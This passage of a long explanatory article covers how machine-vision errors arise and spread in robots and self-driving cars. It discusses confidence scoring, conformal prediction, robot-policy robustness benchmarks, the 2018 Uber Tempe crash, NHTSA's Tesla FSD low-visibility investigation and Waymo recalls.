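4. It combines them into a single score, *w* ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*ᵣ. The weight *w*, chosen on ordinary validation pictures, was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks, so the softmax confidence always counted for more.

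Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of shifted pictures: ImageNet-A, the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, and the 75 versions of ImageNet-C. On their main measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and picture set, and the three losses were negligible. It also matched or beat plain confidence on ObjectNet for all five networks.

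But the improvements were small. The table covers three of the networks. AUROC (called AUC in the chest X-ray study) is here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The last two columns give the number of errors accepted per 1,000 pictures, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Network | AUROC, plain confidence | AUROC, CANARY | Errors accepted, plain confidence | Errors accepted, CANARY |
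|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 155.3 | 153.3 |

CANARY stops at most two more errors per 1,000 pictures, and about 99% of the errors that passed before still pass. These figures are averages over different cut-offs, including some at which the system accepts nearly everything, so some errors would pass even with a perfect score. The averages also don't give the number of errors that would pass at a particular robot's cut-off. Still, they show that CANARY leaves the problem of confident errors largely unsolved.

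Both scores do worst on the hardest pictures. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, AUROC was 0.554 with plain confidence and 0.556 with CANARY, so neither was much better than guessing. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when a picture's features are typical of the wrong class, because the distance is then small.

### Unfamiliar objects

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Most of the methods they tested still gave highly confident answers. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag such inputs with a separate score that should be higher for unfamiliar pictures. If the score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the picture instead of labelling it.

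The simplest score is low softmax confidence. Another, called energy, uses the raw scores:

$$E=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

If every raw score falls by 10, the softmax percentages stay the same but the energy rises by 10. Energy can therefore flag a picture that matches no class well, even if it matches one class much better than the others. Other methods measure how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures, or how much of the picture's features lies in directions where the training features hardly vary. Developers can also train the network on examples of unfamiliar objects, though these may not resemble the ones that appear in use.

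*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods and their combinations on ImageNet. No method was best on every collection of pictures. Randomly altering the training pictures, which also helped on Jeon and colleagues' field data, made unfamiliar objects easier to detect. Difficulty depended strongly on which unfamiliar pictures a test used. Close-ups of textures, among the easier pictures, were easier to detect than pictures from ImageNet's wider list of categories, which were among the harder. A mattress on a road, surrounded by ordinary traffic, is probably closer to the hard cases.

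One common way to test a detector is to set its threshold so that it catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures, then measure the share of familiar pictures it wrongly flags. Even a low share can mean too many false alarms when unfamiliar pictures are rare. If one picture in 1,000 shows something unfamiliar and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it raises about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

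A system should still label a blurry dog as a dog, with less confidence, but it should leave an object outside its known categories unlabeled and treat it as an unknown obstacle. Both kinds of picture differ from the training pictures, so a detector can easily confuse them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding damaged and artistic pictures of known categories to the set that detectors should treat as familiar, and all the methods they tried had serious difficulty. In a car, such a detector might raise an alarm at every object in fog, when a real unknown obstacle would be hardest to see.

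Detecting unfamiliar objects is also a different task from detecting wrong answers. In Shin and Kim's comparison, one method based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 0.49 at separating a vision transformer's right answers from its wrong ones, compared with 0.85 for plain confidence. A system that has to detect both may need a separate score for each.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Minderer and colleagues list among the alternatives to ECE, returns a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. The most common version has four steps:

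1. Set aside *n* labelled pictures that played no part in training, for example 99.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct class. A high value means that the network fitted that picture badly.
3. Choose the share of misses to allow, *α*, for example 10%. Sort the values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here it is the 90th. Call it *q*.
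4. For a new picture, report every class whose confidence is at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.8, the set contains every class with at least 20% confidence. If the model assigns a picture 70% confidence for Samoyed, 25% for Pomeranian and 5% for papillon, the set contains Samoyed and Pomeranian. A large set indicates that the classification is uncertain.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. The proof uses only the order of the values. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the values are sorted. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct class.

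This is an average over all pictures, so the miss rate in a small group can be much higher. If one pedestrian in 34 is a child, the sets could omit "child" for every child and still contain the right answer for more than 90% of pedestrians. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but they need enough labelled examples of each. Very low miss rates also require many pictures. For *α* = 0.01%, it takes at least 9,999, because with fewer the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list and the set must include every class.

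The guarantee no longer holds when the new pictures differ from the calibration pictures. Suppose *q* was calculated from pictures taken on clear days and the robot then works in snow. The network's confidence in the correct class tends to be lower in snow, so the new values are no longer equally likely to take each place, and more of them exceed *q*. If 40% do, the sets contain the right class only 60% of the time, although the system still reports a 90% guarantee. The sets may get larger, which gives some warning, but an overconfident network can keep them small. The sets also cannot contain the right answer if the object's class is not on the network's list.

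Video weakens the guarantee even when the weather stays the same, because errors cluster in successive frames. A 10% miss rate can then mean that the system misses one object in ten for the whole time the object is in view, which is far more dangerous than missing each object in one frame out of ten.

### Decisions within a fraction of a second

Most of these calculations are fast enough for a moving robot, which has 100 milliseconds per frame at ten frames a second. Temperature scaling adds one division per class, and conformal prediction adds one comparison per class. CANARY adds about 0.05 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, though it needs 0.6 gigabytes of memory for its stored features. Ensembles can be too slow. *CoDAT* timed the compact classifier at 18.6 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, so an ensemble of five would take 93 milliseconds and leave almost no time for anything else.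 On the faster Jetson, five runs would take 4 milliseconds.

Deciding what to do about a doubtful answer is harder. A hospital can send a doubtful scan to a doctor, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second while its driver works out what is wrong. If the car braked at every doubtful frame, even a low alarm rate would make it brake far too often. Confidence is more useful for milder responses, such as slowing down a little, checking another sensor or waiting a few frames for a better view. It is also better for detecting slow changes than single errors. A fall in average confidence over half a minute, or 300 frames, can reveal a dirty lens or thickening fog even if no single frame is conclusive.

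All these methods need an output to assess, and a detector that overlooks a child may not produce one. Sometimes the detector has found the object but given it a very low score, as Gupta and colleagues' detector did with some rare objects. A lower cut-off would then recover the object but also produce more false reports. If the detector draws no box at any level of confidence, the warning has to come from another sensor or from a program that detects obstacles without identifying what they are.

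## How does a recognition error reach a robot's actions?

Conventional driving software works in stages. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a car. The camera takes ten pictures of her a second, and a detector draws a box around her in each one. A tracker links the boxes into a single moving object. A predictor estimates where she will walk next, and a planner chooses a path and speed to avoid her. A controller then operates the steering and brakes. Each stage works from the output of the one before, so it can correct an error, pass it on or make it worse.

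### Missed frames

The tracker compensates for most isolated misses. It already has an estimate of the pedestrian's position and speed, so when the detector misses her in one frame, the tracker estimates how far she has walked in that tenth of a second and continues to the next frame. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used tracking to find detector errors automatically. Detectors of that time often lost an object from one frame to the next even when little had moved, while a tracker could still follow the same patch of the image.

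A tracker must eventually drop an object that is no longer detected, or the car would brake for people who had left the road. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which a car approaches a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds.

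If a detector with 99% recall missed frames independently, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and nobody would need to worry about it. But misses cluster, because a dark coat, low sun or an odd pose usually lasts for many frames. If *r* is the recall and *q* the chance of a miss when the detector has also missed the frame before, the chance of missing *k* given frames in a row is

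$$P=(1-r)\,q^{\,k-1}$$

Suppose a detector has 99% recall, and let *q* be the probability that it misses a pedestrian in one frame after missing them in the frame before. The probability that it misses the pedestrian in ten consecutive frames is 0.01 × *q*⁹. This is 10⁻²⁰ if *q* is 0.01, but about one in 260 if *q* is 0.9. If the pedestrian's coat makes the detector miss them in every frame, *q* is 1 and extra frames don't help.

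*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested the effect of gaps in detection in simulated driving, with one car following another. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps mattered much more. At ten frames per second, 99% recall allows ten missed frames in 100 seconds of driving. These are probably harmless if they are scattered, but if they are consecutive, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres without detecting the object.

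### Prediction and braking

Prediction can amplify a small position error. At ten frames per second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between frames. If one of two successive positions is wrong by 20 centimetres, the speed calculated from them is wrong by 2 metres per second, so the person appears to be running or moving backwards. Calculating the speed over a full second cuts the error to 0.2 metres per second, but the predictor then takes longer to detect that someone has started to walk.

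Software can also reject physically implausible movements. In one scenario in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), such checks caught more than 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 metres. They did worse when errors persisted over many frames, because an object that is always misplaced by half a metre still appears to move normally.

Any delay in these stages leaves less distance for braking. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian is 40 metres away and the car starts braking after half a second, it stops just in front of her. If it starts after a full second, it hits her at about 39 km/h.

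### Missed objects and false alarms

Braking at the first faint sign of a person would avoid this delay but cause more false alarms. The table uses invented figures to compare three confidence cut-offs for braking, in a fleet that meets 100 real hazards and a million harmless things that look slightly like them, such as shadows and plastic bags. The last three columns give the total harm if a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed hazard as 10, 50 or 1,000.

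| Cut-off | Hazards missed | False alarms | Miss = 10 | Miss = 50 | Miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,050 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 4 | 100 | 140 | 300 | 4,100 |
| High | 10 | 10 | 110 | 510 | 10,010 |

Each cut-off is best for one of the three weightings of misses against false alarms, and the low one is best when a miss is by far the worse error. Developers can also require an object to appear in three successive frames before the car brakes. This removes false alarms that last only one frame, but it delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

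### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, which used a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

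| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
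| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

Radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds. The Volvo was then about 107 metres away, nearly four times the distance it needed to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared.

The wrong labels did so much harm because the predictor depended on them. It assigned each object a likely goal based on its class, so it predicted that a "vehicle" in the next lane would drive along that lane. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary. Whenever the class changed, it also discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that the pedestrian was moving steadily towards the Volvo's lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, which it never did.

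At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in emergencies while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The operator got no alert during that second. The system then calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Its design did not allow hard braking only to reduce a crash's severity. The Volvo hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

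The one-second delay probably made less difference than it seems. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full permitted braking took 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking under that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only to about 35 mph, compared with about 18 mph if full permitted braking had applied immediately. Most of the chance to slow the car was lost earlier, while the software was changing labels.

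The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but later stages of the system failed to use the warning. The NTSB's timeline attributes every classification of her to radar or lidar. She becomes visible on the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, although investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the footage suggests.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor supervision of operators.

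Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car would usually have given her time to walk clear.

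After the crash, Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence about other unusual cases, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had by then lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

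### Robots controlled by a single network

A vision-language-action model replaces the separate stages with one network. It takes one or more camera pictures, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short series of movements. Developers typically start with a network trained on web pictures and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations in which a person operates the robot remotely. The network doesn't have to produce boxes or class labels, so an engineer can't easily tell whether a failed grasp began with the wrong object, the wrong position or the wrong movement.

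Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and many score above 90%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by barely visible amounts. A network can therefore do well by repeating memorised movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the simulated tasks at a time. The table gives the share of tasks completed by five of the models they tested.

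| Model | Unchanged | Camera position | Arm's starting position | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% |

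Some of these changes were large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. A person could still do the task from the new pictures.

A camera on the robot's wrist helped considerably, because it moves with the arm and its view stays the same when someone moves the main camera. When the main camera's picture was black, three models still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks. When both pictures were black, success fell almost to zero.

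Moving the objects showed how much the models relied on memory. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was moved more than 0.2 distance units in the simulator, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The higher scores for object layout in *LIBERO-Plus* come partly from tasks that only add objects, which several models could ignore. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup, although the instruction still asked for salad dressing.

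*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a similar error by a Google robot model, which was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but moved towards a banana. In the simulator's videos, much of the model's failure with unfamiliar objects came from moving towards the wrong object. These mistakes resemble those that shortcut learning causes in classifiers, except that the output is a movement.

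### Newer models in simulation

Scores on *LIBERO-Plus* have risen quickly. The best of the original models completed 69.6% of all the tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a model trained only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, compared with 96.8% on the unchanged tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a model that also predicts how the scene will change, compared with 98.2% on the unchanged tasks, but says that changes of viewpoint remain unsolved. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six recent models averaged 58.3% after camera changes and 60.4% after changes to the robot.

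Lighting and background now cause much less trouble in simulation. In *RoboLab* (2026), models succeeded 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers varied shadows and colour temperature and changed the light's intensity by a factor of 500. New background and table textures lowered success by less than 5%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* suggests that moving the camera causes more trouble than changing the lighting because it alters the relation between a position in the picture and the movement needed to reach it, not just how the scene looks.

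Training on more viewpoints reduces the camera problem. π0.5 begins with random numbers and adjusts them step by step into a series of movements, in a direction *v* that the network calculates from the picture. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, showed it pairs of pictures of the same simulated scene from two cameras and trained it to reduce

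$$L=L_{\text{demo}}+\lambda\,\|v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{usual}}\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the network's adjustments for both pictures are from those that lead to the demonstrated movement. The second term penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two cameras, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty.

All versions ran without the wrist camera. When trained from one viewpoint, π0.5 completed 91.1% of tasks from that viewpoint but 16.8% after camera changes. Training on the paired pictures without the penalty raised completion after camera changes to 79.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.2%, so most of the gain came from more varied pictures.

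### Physical trials

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-REPLICA* that simulation can overestimate how well a robot will perform. Huang, Wei and colleagues therefore repeated their camera test with a real arm and three tasks. After training with three cameras but without the penalty, the robot succeeded in 80 of 90 trials from those cameras' positions, but in only 48 of 90 from three new positions. With the penalty, it succeeded in 67 of 90 trials from the new positions. The hardest task was lifting headphones off a stand, which succeeded in 14 of 30 trials from the new positions even with the penalty. Some views hid the thin headband, and no training method can recover details missing from the image.

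*Ego Guidance* (2026) tested π0.5 on two physical tasks, with ten trials in each condition.

| Condition | Moving a cucumber | Handing over a flower |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | 9 |
| Different lighting | 7 | 5 |
| Checkered tablecloth | 7 | 2 |
| Extra objects on the table | 4 | 3 |

With ten trials, a drop from nine successes to seven could easily be chance, but a drop from nine to two is very unlikely to be. The study's own model did slightly better than π0.5 on the cucumber under all three changes. On the flower, it succeeded twice with different lighting, twice with the tablecloth and never with extra objects. Improvement on one task is therefore poor evidence of general robustness.

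Lighting seems to matter more in physical trials than in simulation. *Mask World Model* (2026) ran 20 trials of each of four tasks for each change in conditions. Its model kept 62% of its normal success rate overall, more than any other model tested. It succeeded in 56.3% of trials under brighter or dimmer light and 42.5% with objects of unfamiliar colours. The comparison with *RoboLab* is loose because the models and tasks differ, but good results under simulated lighting do not replace a test with real lamps and a real camera.

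Broad training helps robots cope with changed conditions, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute trained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, then trained copies of it further for single tasks. The team tested the robots in simulation and in 1,800 physical trials, with blind physical comparisons. Changed conditions lowered success on most tasks. In simulation, the broadly trained robots did significantly better than robots trained on one task alone in 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and in 10 of 16 under changed ones.

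All these tests count failed tasks, but a failed task can be harmless, as when the arm drops a cucumber. To estimate danger, a developer would also need to record what the arm did when it failed, such as whether it stopped or struck something.

### How a robot's own movements change what it sees

A robot's mistake affects the next picture its camera takes, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. If an arm moves two centimetres too far to the left, the next picture shows it in a position that was rare in the training demonstrations. The network is less reliable on such a picture, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

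Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each step has a 1% chance of an error that puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation. If it never recovers, it spends an average of 37 steps off course, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would mislabel one photograph in 100. If the robot has a 20% chance of recovering at each later step, the average falls to about five steps. The ability to recover can therefore matter more than a small improvement in accuracy.

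The tests that changed the arm's starting position give indirect evidence of how well models cope with such situations. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, even though the objects, lighting and main camera stayed the same. The researchers imposed the unfamiliar position, so the result does not show how often a robot's own errors would lead to one. *ΔWAM* reports a 96.2% success rate for the same kind of change, so networks can learn to handle it, at least in simulation.

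A moving camera makes every view slightly new. In the physical tests in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), a person moved a handheld camera while the robot worked. Success averaged 43% across simulated and physical tasks, 15.6% lower than with stationary cameras. The researchers suggest that the robot had to keep correcting its movements to stay on familiar paths, and that motion blur may have made the physical tasks harder.

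New views can also help a robot correct a mistake. A pedestrian fills more of the picture as a car approaches, and an arm that has missed a cup can look again and reach further. This works only if the network responds to the new picture. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing.

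## What do road crashes and tests show about machine vision?

Crashes are harder to interpret than test scores because they usually have several causes, and nobody knows how often the system handled similar situations correctly. But one US investigation, into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), deals directly with cameras that could not see well enough. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises and remains responsible.

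The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened the investigation on October 17, 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a 2021 Tesla Model Y killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the investigation's first stage, counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

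On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its Tesla investigation to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last step before a recall. According to a second summary under the same title, NHTSA estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage, and lists six more incidents that may be related.

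### Software that checks whether the cameras can see

Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

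The two failures can have a common cause. Low sun may wash out the car ahead in the camera image, and the software that estimates visibility relies on the same image. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many pictures of fog, glare and dust it used to train two versions of this software, so the warning apparently comes from a trained network too. Such a network can miss unusual conditions just as a detector misses unusual objects.

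A warning also has to come early. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), its driver needs two seconds to take over, and it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 60 metres before braking starts and another 64 metres before it stops. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 80 metres away, an alert at that moment leaves only 20 metres for braking, and the collision happens at about 90 km/h. So the software has to recognise the fog itself and respond before any obstacle is visible.

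Tesla began developing an update to the software on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report on it. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

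Another change in 2024 made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable. Tesla changed it from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2. NHTSA asks why Tesla did this and whether it tested the effect on drivers. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. A softer alert could be justified, because drivers learn to ignore a system that often gives false warnings, but the driver is also the only backup when the cameras fail.

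Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, because the number of miles these vehicles drove with FSD in fog and glare is unknown. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating the risk in fog would require the mileage driven in fog.

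### The "Radar Saves Us" document

The July letter contains 24 requests. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the regulator is demanding all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", including emails, meeting notes, safety assessments and test records. According to the letter, Tesla had already submitted the document itself during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras.

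The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but the public can't check the document's contents. It could describe crashes that radar prevented, or a few problems that engineers later solved another way. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the investigation's public file were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

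NHTSA's other requests may produce more useful evidence. It asks for the greatest distance at which FSD's sensors can detect an object, and the greatest at which they can classify it, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once the condition comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. With these figures, an engineer could do the braking calculation above for the real system.

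Tesla originally had until August 12 to answer, with penalties of up to $27,874 per day for failing to comply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash, but kept the original deadline for the detection distances. No recall or closure of the case had been reported by early October 2026.

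NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that a small number of Tesla Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3. A warning to take over is useless in such a car, so the software must slow down or stop by itself when its cameras don't have a clear view. NHTSA's inquiry concerns the Cybercab's certification under federal safety standards and makes no finding about its cameras.

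### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

| Sensor | What it measures | Where it does well | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour of the light from each direction | Signs, traffic lights, lane markings, fine detail | Glare, darkness, fog, dust, dirty lenses; distance must be inferred |
| Radar | Distance and approach speed, from reflected radio waves | Darkness, fog, dust, moving vehicles | Fine outlines; separating a stopped car from a bridge or sign |
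| Lidar | Distance, from reflected laser pulses | Darkness, the shape and position of objects | Thick fog, heavy snow and dust; colours and text |

Fog scatters light on its way from an object to the camera. If *C*₀ is the contrast between an object and its background close up, the contrast from a distance *d* is approximately

$$C=C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

where *β* is larger in thicker fog. If visibility is 100 metres, in the usual sense that contrast there has dropped to 5%, *β* is about 0.03 per metre. A car 50 metres away then keeps about 22% of its contrast. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so its echo from 50 metres has only about 5% of its clear-air strength. The droplets also produce echoes of their own. Jalopnik writes that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which is about right for radar but too generous to lidar in fog. In sun glare, lidar has a clearer advantage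 because it supplies its own light.

Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust with little loss. Waves this long also give a blurred view, because the smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, this is 0.039 radians, or almost 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres. That is wider than a traffic lane, so such a radar may not distinguish a stopped car in its own lane from one in the next lane.

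Radar measures speed very well, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. But a stopped lorry, a road sign and a bridge all approach a moving car at the same speed. Software that ignores such echoes to avoid braking for bridges may therefore miss the lorry. Newer imaging radars reduce the problem by using many antennas to get a sharper view.

### The dispute over using cameras alone

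Jalopnik quotes two arguments that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made in defense of removing radar. He said Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar added more noise than information. He also said that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution.

The engineering problem in the first argument is real. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that in glare a camera system misses 40 of 100 obstacles, a radar misses 10, and their misses are independent. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 4, but it also brakes for nearly every false alarm from either sensor. If it brakes only when both report one, it has few false alarms but misses 46, more than with the camera alone. A second sensor therefore improves safety only if the software can determine which one to trust at the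 moment. A radar that often mistakes bridges for obstacles could well make a good camera system worse on a clear day.

NHTSA, however, is investigating crashes in poor visibility, not on clear days. Glare and dust degrade camera images but hardly affect radar, so software that relies more on radar in those conditions should miss fewer vehicles. The strength of Musk's argument depends on how often the cameras are degraded and how reliably the software detects this, and the nine crashes raise doubts about that detection.

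The comparison with people shows that light alone carries enough information for driving, at least when a human brain interprets it, but not that current cameras and networks can extract that information. People also crash in fog, and they can shade their eyes, move their heads or decide to pull over. Jalopnik makes the critics' main argument, that there is no reason to limit a car to human senses when it can sense things people cannot see.

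Musk may not reject radar in principle. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's, recounts that he overruled engineers who warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras. It adds that he later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. If this second-hand account is accurate, the disagreement is partly about which radars a company could buy in 2021.

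On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described another answer to glare, a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the degradation. The method presumably gives the network the camera's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for viewing, which can lose detail in very bright and very dark areas. It could recover a car that is faintly present in the raw readings, but not one hidden by fog or by pixels that have reached their maximum value. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether the method would have improved detection in each crash.

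Tesla's public claims are much broader than the evidence it has published. NHTSA lists 15 statements for the company to justify. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to watch the road when conditions impair the cameras.

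The 2018 Uber crash showed that additional sensors don't guarantee that a car will respond properly. Adding radar to existing Teslas would also be difficult. Jalopnik notes that a recall could in theory reactivate the radar in older cars, but cars built without it would probably have to depend on another software update.

### Waymo's recalls: failing to see and failing to decide

A car can detect an object and still hit it if it wrongly predicts how the object will move. In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis, which use cameras, radar and lidar, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. The taxis had detected the pickup, but Waymo said their software had wrongly predicted its motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different ways. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles.

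In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo reported that the software had assigned the pole a low "damage score", a measure of how much harm hitting an object would do. The fault was in this score, so a better object detector would not necessarily have prevented the crash. The remedy, for 672 vehicles, included a change to the score and a map showing the hard edge of the road.

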